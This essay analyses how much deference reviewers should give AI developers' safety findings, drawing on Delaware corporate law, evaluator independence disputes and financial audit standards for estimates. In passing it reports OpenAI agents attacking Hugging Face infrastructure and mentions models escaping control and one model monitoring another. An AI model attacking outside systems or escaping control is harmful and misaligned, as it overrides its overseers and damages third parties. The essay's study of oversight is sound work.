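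The post acknowledges that nobody has yet brought such a case, and that no court has held that AI safety is as central to a developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. SolarWinds shareholders sued the company's directors after hackers used its software updates to break into thousands of customers' networks, but the suit failed. Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless the directors ignored warnings in bad faith or the company broke the law. Such a case would therefore depend heavily on whether dangerous AI capabilities count as a legal matter rather than a pure business risk. California's SB 53 strengthens the argument that they do, since it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Stanford Law School stresses that for the most capable developers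 this law and the oversight duty "govern the same board," though a breach of the California law would not by itself prove bad faith.

According to the post, a board has a bad faith problem if it ignored its lawyers' advice about SB 53, but only a governance problem if its lawyers never mentioned the law. The doctrine may therefore make directors safer if they hear less, unless they hear so little that a court would find they had no reporting system at all.

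Other scholarship concerns directors' duties when they use AI themselves. According to the post, Helleringer and Möslein argue that directors may one day count as informed only if they used the AI tools available to them, but no court has adopted this argument. Matera (2026) argues that companies that delegate oversight to opaque AI systems will find it harder to prove good faith but will also leave courts a fuller record. A developer that has one model monitor another would face the same trade-off.

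### Who agreed to take the risk

Courts defer to directors partly because judges doubt their own competence to assess business decisions. Allen feared second-guessing by "ill-equipped judges or juries," and most judges would understand a virology test even less well than a merger. But directors may lack the relevant expertise too. Allen quotes an older opinion in which Judge Learned Hand observed that directors "are not specialists like lawyers or doctors," and according to the Boeing complaint, many of that company's directors were political insiders or had come from finance. A professional model evaluator may well know more about uplift trials than the board that approved the release. Expertise is therefore a good reason to trust the developer's testers about their tests, but a much weaker reason to trust its directors.

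The second reason is hindsight, since people who know that a venture failed tend to think the failure was predictable. This is a concern when a court reviews a release after an attack, but less of one when an evaluator reviews the decision before release or while nothing has gone wrong.

The other reasons are about what shareholders want. Suppose 100 companies each stake $10 million on separate projects, each with an even chance of returning $30 million or nothing. Each company has a 50% chance of losing its stake, but an investor who owns them all has less than one chance in a thousand of losing money overall. Directors who had to repay failed stakes themselves would refuse such projects, and investors would be poorer. Shareholders who dislike a company's risks can spread their money more widely, sell their shares or vote to replace the directors. Allen wrote that shareholders who wanted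 better judgment "should have elected other directors."

Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing a model would add $2 billion to the value of a developer worth $500 billion. The release also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so their expected loss from the catastrophe is $0.5 billion, and the release is worth $1.5 billion to them. The expected loss to everyone else is $10 billion. Directors who serve their shareholders faithfully would release the model, and the business judgment rule would protect them. The benefits to users might be large enough to justify the release, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check.

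Most of the people who would bear that $10 billion get no return for it. They can't sell their exposure or vote for directors. Many would never have used the product, since, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out, the risks arise during development too, for instance if a model is stolen or escapes control. Diversification doesn't help them, and it wouldn't help shareholders much either. An investor in 100 companies can absorb one failed project, but a pandemic would damage nearly all 100.

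Company law takes little account of people outside a company who are harmed by its directors' decisions. In the Boeing case, Vice Chancellor Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but her ruling concerned "another set of victims," the company and its stockholders. The claim belonged to Boeing, so any money recovered from the directors would go to the company.

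Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Outsiders can't enforce this requirement in court, because under Delaware's statute the directors owe them no duty and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. An informed, disinterested decision also satisfies the statute unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A Harvard Law Review article, as summarized by Longterm Wiki, argues that commercial pressure wears down AI companies' ethical commitments and that boards and directors' duties do too little to stop it.

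Someone who accepts all of this could still favor deference. When the victims are strangers instead of shareholders, jurors understand virology no better and hindsight misleads them just as much. Developers who expected to pay whenever a jury disagreed with their judgment might hold back models that would do far more good than harm. They might also run fewer tests and keep fewer records, to leave less evidence for plaintiffs. The alarm after *Van Gorkom* shows that directors react to the threat of liability, and Allen thought that making liability hard to prove made qualified people more willing to serve on boards.

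These are good reasons for protecting directors from damages, but weaker reasons for a reviewer to accept a developer's conclusions. Nobody has to pay anything when METR disagrees with Anthropic, so its reviews should frighten developers much less than lawsuits do. Developers would have more to fear if a reviewer could block a release. Under the oversight duty, directors also take a risk if they leave no record of what they did. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,000 documents before filing their complaint, and Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that any helpful evidence missing from them did not exist. In the invented release, a reviewer could accept the developer's estimate of one in 1,000 and still object that strangers would bear most of the loss.

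## Whether commercial conflicts of interest should cost developers deference

Delaware courts presume that directors decided properly only if the directors had nothing personal to gain. Directors who did gain have to justify the decision, sometimes including the fairness of the price. An AI developer nearly always gains when it finds that its model is below a capability threshold, because it can release the model sooner and with cheaper safeguards. A reviewer who applied the Delaware rule strictly to AI developers would stop deferring to them altogether.

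### What a developer stands to gain

A developer judges the risks of a product it built, and many of its staff own shares whose value depends on that product. Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be very large stock market listings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Delaying a release also costs more when a rival is about to launch. Companies in many industries face these pressures, but AI developers have written one of them, competition from rivals, into their safety frameworks.

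According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels." The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally because, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It adds that this has not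 happened yet. It has made some "competitor-contingent commitments" to stay in line with the industry-wide measures when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

In a discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive." The change is large, but version 2 was not entirely unconditional. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

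OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

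The reasoning behind these clauses is reasonable, since one careful company can do little about a danger that others have already created. But every company can use the same argument. Suppose five developers each release a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that four fifths of the added risk comes from the others, but together they still add five percentage points.

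These clauses also weaken the usual argument for deference, which is that insiders know their own model best. To use such a clause, they have to judge a rival's model and safeguards without inside knowledge, and they have a motive to judge them harshly. An evaluator who has worked inside several companies, as METR has, may know more than any of them.

### How company law treats conflicted decisions

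In 1978 Signal, a company that owned 50.5% of the manufacturer UOP, bought the remaining shares for $21 each. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal had used UOP's information to calculate that Signal could sensibly pay up to $24. They gave their study to Signal but not to UOP's other directors. At $24, Signal's expected return would have fallen only from 15.7% to 15.5%, and UOP's minority shareholders would have received over $17 million more.

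In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors on both sides of a deal must prove its entire fairness. Judges consider fair price and fair dealing, which covers matters such as the deal's timing, who proposed it and what the directors disclosed, and then reach a single conclusion on both. This standard is the closest company law comes to de novo review.

Anthropic described the factor-of-two threshold differently in public than in private, which somewhat resembles the UOP directors hiding their study. But Anthropic gave METR the private version, while the directors showed their study to nobody who might have objected.

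Delaware also has intermediate tests for cases in which directors' motives are suspect but may be good. One such case is resistance to a takeover, which can protect shareholders from a poor offer or just protect the directors' jobs. In 1985 Mesa Petroleum offered $54 a share in cash for enough of the oil company Unocal to gain a majority, and planned to pay the remaining shareholders in risky bonds. Unocal's board responded by offering to buy back shares at $72 from everyone except Mesa.

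The court in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985) wrote of an "omnipresent specter" that directors resisting a takeover may be acting for themselves. It required them to show that they had investigated in good faith, had reasonable grounds to see a threat, and had responded reasonably to it. Unocal's directors met this test, and their case was stronger because most of them were outsiders.

*Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, its directors must try to get shareholders the best price. Revlon's board had favored one bidder partly because that bidder would protect the value of notes whose holders were threatening to sue the directors, and the court blocked the arrangement. Later rulings explained that directors in a sale need to make a reasonable decision, not a perfect one. This standard is still much stricter than the ordinary presumption,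 because the judge examines whether the decision was actually reasonable.

The *Unocal* test would suit the competitor clauses with hardly any change. A developer that wanted to relax its safeguards would have to show that it had investigated properly, that it had reasonable grounds to believe a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable protection, and that the reduction in its own safeguards was proportionate. OpenAI has promised something close to this, but its clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree that it has kept the promise.

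### Procedures that restore deference

In a footnote to *Weinberger*, the court said the result could have been entirely different if UOP had appointed an independent committee to negotiate with Signal. Delaware judges have since worked out in detail how much deference to give such a committee.

The main case is *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), usually called *MFW*. The investor Ronald Perelman controlled 43% of M&F Worldwide and offered to buy the rest. He said at the start that he would go ahead only if an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders both approved. The court ruled that when a controlling shareholder accepts both conditions in advance, courts review the deal under the business judgment rule instead of entire fairness. The committee must be free to choose its own advisers and reject the offer definitively, and it must negotiate with care. The other shareholders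 must vote with full information and without coercion.

The court confirmed in *In re Match Group* (2024) that a controller who wants the presumption needs both protections in other kinds of self-interested deals too. Many companies disliked this. Tesla and some others had already moved their legal home out of Delaware or were planning to, and the state depends heavily on the fees companies pay to be based there.

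In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed SB 21. Under the statute, either committee approval or a vote of the other shareholders is enough to protect most deals with a controlling shareholder. A controller who wants to take a company private still needs both. The statute also narrows the definition of a controller and makes it harder to challenge the independence of a listed company's director once the board has found that the director meets stock exchange rules. In early 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the statute in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, rejecting shareholders' argument that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to give relief in such cases.

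Companies got an easier standard of review under Delaware's SB 21 partly because they could reincorporate in another state, though there may also have been good reasons for the change, such as making the law more predictable. AI developers are in an even stronger position because they choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms with them.

### Why a conflict is not enough by itself

Delaware's conflict rules cover gains that directors do not share with the other shareholders. A director who approves a new factory because it will raise the share price is doing the job properly. If ordinary profit counted as a conflict, every business decision would be conflicted and the business judgment rule would protect nobody. A board that releases an AI model to make money for its shareholders would therefore not normally trigger entire fairness review. The conflict that matters in AI is between the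 company and outsiders, which company law mostly does not address.

A reviewer can still apply the underlying idea, which is to trust decision-makers less when their interests conflict with those of the people they could harm. How much less depends on how strongly those interests distort the decision. In the earlier example, with a threshold at an uplift of 2.0, suppose the true uplift is equally likely to be 1.8 or 2.2, and the developer's estimate has a standard error of 0.2. An unbiased developer says "below" whenever its estimate is under 2.0. A biased one says "below" unless its estimate exceeds 2.2. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the reviewer's independent estimate has a standard error of 0.3.

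| | Unbiased developer | Biased developer |
|---|---|---|
| How often "below" is correct | 84% | 66% |
| Best margin for the reviewer | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| How often "above" is correct | 84% | 96% |

The bias removes more than half of the deference the developer would otherwise deserve, but not all of it. The margin reaches zero only when the developer would say "below" whatever its tests showed. The biased developer is also more believable than an unbiased one when it says "above." A conflict is therefore a reason to shrink the margin for favorable findings. A reviewer who drops the margin entirely will rely on weaker evidence to overturn some sound decisions.

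A developer with a commercial conflict of interest still has inside knowledge. Its testers know which participants in a trial had laboratory training, even if their employer would like a low score. The conflict is a reason to check the records of why those participants were excluded, but it doesn't make the reviewer better informed than the testers about the exclusion.

Defenders of developers also point out that many employees took their jobs because they worry about the technology. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that OpenAI is rethinking a range of safety strategies in response to fears from its employees and others. Staff concern offers some protection if worried employees can object and the decision-maker has to listen. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its internal channels for reporting breaches of its scaling policy and added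 a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. But Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

Employees can also misjudge risk out of good motives. If they believe that their company is the most careful one, they have a sincere reason to want it to stay ahead, and they may therefore accept a weak argument for releasing a model. Anthropic gives a version of this reason for making commitments that depend on what its competitors do, warning that responsible developers who stop would lose their ability to do safety research.

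### Deference that a developer has to earn

The *MFW* ruling suggests a compromise in which a developer's favorable findings receive little deference by default, and more if the developer gives the decision to someone independent. That person or committee would need to choose its own experts, be able to refuse, and have no bonus or shares that depend on the release. It would also have to be involved before the company announced a launch date, since Perelman's conditions counted only because he accepted them before bargaining began.

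No developer's arrangements clearly meet all of these conditions. Anthropic comes fairly close with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers for risk reports, and the company must brief it regularly. These powers do not extend to release decisions, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made under the process used for Claude Opus 4. The board committees required by the White House accord will also receive reports, but the accord does not let them veto a launch.

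The second protection in *MFW* has no equivalent in AI, because the people a model might harm get no vote on its release. A reviewer should therefore be wary of restoring full deference just because a committee approved the release, even though SB 21 accepts committee approval alone for most deals. The reviewer could reasonably accept the committee's view of disputed test results while still reviewing how much risk the company imposed on others.

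Anthropic writes in its policy that the best approach would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Developers would then no longer make the final judgment, so the question of how much deference to give them would mostly disappear.

### Who pays the reviewer

Taking the judgment away from a conflicted developer helps only if the reviewer is less conflicted. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, offers unusually good evidence on this. The state requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants traditionally chose and paid their auditors.

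*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a test of a different system, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the rest on the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers remeasured a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

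Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants audited under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so a few dishonest firms don't fully explain the old results.

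Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from the fear of a second measurement. AI reviews also have no obvious equivalent of that second measurement. An engineer can return to a chimney with another instrument, but a second expert who disagrees about whether a risk is "very low" hasn't shown that the first one lied. Random assignment from a central pool is the easiest part to transfer, because an evaluator who doesn't depend on the developer for the next contract has less to lose by disagreeing.

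Money can also bias people who are trying to be honest. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes two experiments. In the first, students playing the auditor of either the buyer or the seller of a company read identical information and estimated the company's value. Although they were rewarded for private estimates close to those of impartial experts, the seller's auditors gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyer's auditors did. In the second, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those told to imagine that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. No real client would have paid or dismissed them, which suggests that taking a side was enough to bias their judgment.

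Ambiguous judgments are more open to this kind of bias, and risk determinations involve many of them. A reviewer who grades an argument as "mostly" convincing can be biased more easily than one who reads a meter.

Desai recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before work begins. Disclosure helps readers know what to look for, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help others guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20, and those who also had to disclose that incentive suggested about $24. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. Desai also recommends independent quality review of assessors' work, which would catch exaggeration better than disclosure would.

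Anthropic's criteria for independence look strict. Besides barring equity holdings, Anthropic wants evaluators not to depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing this contract, but its evaluators will have to criticize a major business partner.

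METR avoids a financial conflict by taking no payment for its reviews, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to avoid a quarrel if it expects to return the next year. The White House's informal supervision of the federal testing center, reported by PBS News, suggests that government money would bring its own pressures.

Close contact between auditors and developers can have a similar effect. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks, and find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture." But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people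 more than to documents, so keeping them at a distance would make their reviews worse. Rotating auditors between companies would limit these friendships while still letting auditors talk to staff.

Other conflicts of interest might incline an evaluator to see danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked certain evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. Such ties are a reason to examine an evaluator's alarming findings more closely, but they make its reassuring findings more convincing, just as a biased developer is most believable when it reports high risk.

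### Who controls the reviewer's report

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On October 13 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators could carry them to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators work and whether to bar embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once.

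Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that the report did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and findings and decided what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms as they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

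Anthropic's reply fits its arrangement with METR, an old partner, which Boero (2026) described a few days later in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and which includes no veto. But the company's approach to new firms is hard to justify on grounds of independence. A new evaluator has no reputation to protect it in a dispute, and it probably needs the contract more than an established one does. Anthropic could help new evaluators understand the models through comments that they would be free to reject.

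The companies' worry about secrets is genuine. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the laboratories treat as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For instance, both a competitor and a reviewer would want to know how much computing power went into a model. The ban on working at two companies would also make it hard for evaluators to check a developer's claim that a competitor had weaker safeguards, because those who had seen only one company could not compare it with its rivals.

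An evaluator can also lose control of an assessment before it starts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but with a faulty argument it lets the company repair the reasoning before anyone learns how bad it was, as happened with Anthropic's first sabotage report. The choice of areas matters too. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Washington civil liberties group CDT, cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

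The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in August 2026 of OpenAI agents that had attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their staff spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand logs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove nonpublic information, and the investigators said they had identified every exclusion relevant to their conclusions. They also acknowledged changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. Some of those changes may have been improvements. Readers can see a marked redaction, but they can't tell whether a criticism was softened unless the evaluator also publishes the draft.

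## How financial auditors test management's estimates

A bank has to estimate how much of the money it has lent will not be repaid and put a single figure in its accounts. An auditor then has to decide whether to accept that figure. The auditor knows less about the loans than the bank does, and the bank usually pays the auditor and would prefer a flattering number. Reviewers of AI developers face much the same difficulties, but auditors have detailed written rules for dealing with them.

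### Why auditors cannot simply confirm an estimate

The main international rules are in ISA 540 (Revised), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The Philippine standard-setter, the AASC, adopted it and reprinted the full text in *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*. Under ISA 540, an accounting estimate is a monetary amount with "estimation uncertainty," meaning nobody can measure it precisely. The US equivalent is *AS 2501*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

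Estimates include the cost of future warranty claims, the likely result of a lawsuit and the value of a business the company has bought. "Other than cash, most items are estimated," the accounting professor Dennis Beresford told Compliance Week. An auditor can confirm a cash balance with the bank, but nobody can confirm next year's loan losses, so the auditor asks whether the estimate is reasonable. Under ISA 540, an estimate is reasonable if the company has properly applied the accounting rules when choosing its method, its figure and what it tells readers about the uncertainty.

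Both standards offer the same three approaches, which auditors can use separately or together.

To test management's process, the auditor checks the company's method, data, arithmetic and assumptions. AS 2501 requires auditors to identify the significant assumptions, such as those that are easy to manipulate or where a small change would greatly alter the estimate. The assumptions also have to be consistent with one another. If a bank assumes rising unemployment when valuing its property but falling unemployment when estimating its loan losses, the auditor should object, even if either forecast would be defensible alone.

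The auditor can **build an independent estimate**, using a different model or management's model with different assumptions. The result can be a single figure or a range, but a range may include only reasonable outcomes that the evidence supports. This approach starts like de novo review, but an auditor who arrives at a range defers to management on any figure within it. The range has a similar effect to the margin in the earlier uplift example, except that its width depends on the evidence about the loans and not on how often management has been right.

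**Using later events.** Auditors usually finish their work weeks or months after the date of the accounts, so they can look at what has happened since. AS 2501 counts later events only as far as they reflect conditions at the date of the estimate. A borrower's bankruptcy in February is good evidence about the December loan-loss figure if the borrower was already failing in December, but not if the cause was a flood that destroyed its only factory in January. METR's use of the uneventful weeks after Claude Opus 4.6's release as evidence would largely satisfy this rule, since people were using the same model that Anthropic had assessed.

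ISA 540 also covers cases where managers have not adequately addressed the uncertainty in their estimate. The auditor first asks them to do more, such as showing how the estimate changes under other assumptions. If their response is inadequate, the auditor develops an independent figure or range where practicable, taking care not to take over management's job.

### A loan-loss figure of 100

Auditors do not insist on correcting every small error. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* states the usual test from the auditor's side: a misstatement is material if the auditor thinks it would affect a reasonable user's judgment. In practice, auditors turn this test into an amount, often a percentage of profit.

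Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion and expects to earn $200 million this year. The auditor sets materiality at 5% of profit, or $10 million. Management estimates loan losses at $100 million, which is 1% of the lending. The auditor tries other forecasts and concludes that any figure from $95 million to $125 million is reasonable.

Management's 100 is within the range, so the auditor can accept it. The auditor may think that 110 is more likely, but that alone doesn't make 100 wrong. The conclusion changes if management chooses a different figure or if the evidence is precise enough to support a single number:

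| Management's figure | What the auditor's evidence supports | Misstatement | Material on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 to 125 | None | No |
| 90 | 95 to 125 | 5 | No |
| 80 | 95 to 125 | 15 | Yes |
| 100 | 112 | 12 | Yes |

Under ISA 540, the auditor measures a misstatement from the nearest end of the auditor's range. If the range is 95 to 125, a management estimate of 90 is misstated by 5, even though it is 20 below the midpoint. The auditor would still add the 5 to any other errors in the accounts.

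The range is three times as wide as materiality. If the whole loss counts against this year's profit, the bank could report a profit anywhere from $175 million to $205 million and the auditor could accept it. Yet the same auditor would object to an arithmetic mistake of $11 million elsewhere. Under ISA 540, ranges can be several times materiality, especially in banking and insurance. Auditors with such a wide range should consider whether they have enough evidence and pay more attention to whether the accounts explain the uncertainty. A reader who sees only "100" learns much less than one who also sees that 125 would have been reasonable.

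### When every estimate leans the same way

A lower loan-loss figure means a higher profit, and $100 million is only a sixth of the way up from the bottom of the range. The auditor can infer almost nothing about management's honesty from this one estimate. But suppose the bank makes five similar estimates, for lawsuits, pensions and so on. Each has a reasonable range of $95 million to $125 million, and management records each at $100 million. Every estimate passes, but together they add $50 million to profit compared with the midpoints, which is five times materiality.

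If an unbiased management were equally likely to choose any figure in a range, and chose each one independently, the chance that all five would fall in the lowest sixth is

(1/6)⁵ = 1/7,776

The total is suspicious too. Adding up the ends of the five ranges gives 475 to 625, but the highs and lows of unbiased estimates would partly cancel out, so 95% of their totals would fall between about 512 and 588. The bank's total of 500 is 12 below the low end of that range, a gap larger than materiality, although each of the five estimates is reasonable on its own.

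A company's estimates are rarely independent of one another. Managers who sincerely expect a strong economy will choose low figures for several of them, so the auditor should look for a shared assumption before suspecting manipulation. Under ISA 540, a consistent lean in one direction is a sign of possible bias but not in itself a misstatement. The auditor must still consider what the lean means for the rest of the audit, including whether the accounts as a whole can still be right. Bias is fraud if managers intended to mislead.

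AS 2501 also requires auditors to consider the cumulative effect of changes in estimates. Suppose management recorded $120 million last year and $100 million this year, and the reasonable range stayed the same. The reduction adds $20 million to profit, but an auditor who looked at each year separately would accept both figures.

### How these audits go wrong

Auditors have often failed to question estimates as the standards require. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to find out why problems persisted after years of investment by firms and regulators. The auditors tended to verify management's model piece by piece instead of asking whether the whole estimate made sense. Such an auditor might check a growth rate against the company's budget and an interest rate against a published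 source, and never notice that together they imply the company will outgrow its entire market. The researchers attribute the habit partly to institutional pressures on auditors. Their sample is too small to show how common it is.

US inspectors have described similar failings. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff paper on auditors of smaller companies, reports that some auditors never identified the significant assumptions behind an estimate. Others tested the assumptions only by questioning management or redoing the arithmetic. The staff also warn that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it.

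An AI evaluator who grades a risk report claim by claim could likewise miss a flaw in the overall argument. METR avoided this in its May 2026 review, when it noticed that Anthropic had left out acceleration short of full automation.

Some estimates are too uncertain for even the best auditor to verify precisely. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012), in *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, examine estimates whose uncertainty is many times greater than materiality, and ask whether regulators and standard-setters have come to demand more assurance than auditors can give. The invented bank shows how easily uncertainty can exceed materiality. Its materiality of 10 is only 0.1% of its lending, so to get the loss right to within a material amount, the auditor would have to know whether 1.0% or 1.1% of the money will be lost, and nobody can forecast that precisely. Christensen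 and colleagues therefore discuss changing what companies report as well as how auditors work. *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists*, a paper on the amended US standards, predicted that they would change little, partly because no auditing rule can reduce the uncertainty.

The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

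| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The rates cover whole audits, not just estimates, and inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. But failures in testing estimates were among the most common at both BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025. Audit regulators elsewhere find similar problems. IFIAR's *2025 Annual Survey of Inspection Findings* (2026), which covers 52 jurisdictions, reports that 35% of inspected audits had at least one significant deficiency. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* lists estimates among the areas where inspectors most often found problems in listed companies' audits.

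The sharp US improvement may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the recent trend would have brought the four largest firms down to between 14% and 17%, not 8%. Under the Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the board's budget. Firms can ask the board to remove findings from a draft report and can then appeal to the SEC, which is supposed to overturn a finding only if it is arbitrary and capricious. These challenges are confidential, so the post's suggestion that some succeeded is speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but outsiders can't tell whether the improvement reflects better audits or more lenient inspections.

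A deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong, just as METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence didn't mean that the risk was high. According to *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the auditors' trade body, the CAQ, only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is reassuring about plain errors but less so about estimates, because when a reasonable estimate turns out to be wrong, the company normally adjusts its current accounts instead of restating old ones. A biased figure within a wide range of reasonable estimates would therefore not appear in the count.

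### The 2008 plan to protect accounting judgments

In the years before the financial crisis, US companies and auditors complained that regulators overruled reasonable judgments after the fact. As a remedy, an SEC advisory committee proposed in February 2008 that the SEC adopt a "judgment framework" for accounting and that the PCAOB adopt a similar one for auditing (reprinted in PCAOB's *Panel Discussion*, 2008).

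A company following the framework would think an issue through critically and in good faith before deciding, and would record the alternatives and its conclusion at the time. The committee listed nine things to consider, including the facts reasonably available, the pros and cons of each alternative, how other companies handle the issue, and how reliable the data and assumptions are. Regulators would ask whether the judgment was reasonable, not whether they would have made it themselves. They would not redo the analysis or rely on facts that emerged later. The framework is one of the clearest descriptions of reasonableness review for expert judgments outside the courts.

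The committee left regulators free to question a judgment and order the company to correct it, even if the company had completed every step. A company that skipped steps might still have made a reasonable judgment. Auditors who disagreed with a client could still refuse to approve its accounts.

Some people wanted a safe harbor, a legal defense for anyone who followed the framework, but the committee was unsure whether the SEC had the power to create one. Regulators worried that companies would defend plain errors as "reasonable judgments." Ed Nusbaum, then chief executive of Grant Thornton and a committee member, conceded to Compliance Week that companies and auditors would have more paperwork, but he had come to support the idea because he thought it would improve the judgments. Scott Taub, a former acting chief accountant of the SEC, told the committee in *Opening Remarks of Scott A. Taub*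 (2008) that no issue at the SEC had troubled him more than how to bring more professional judgment into financial reporting.

The committee also recognized that no framework for careful judgment could correct weaknesses in the accounting rules themselves. US rules often let a company choose between several methods without having to pick the best one. Likewise, a developer can apply a badly designed safety framework with great care.

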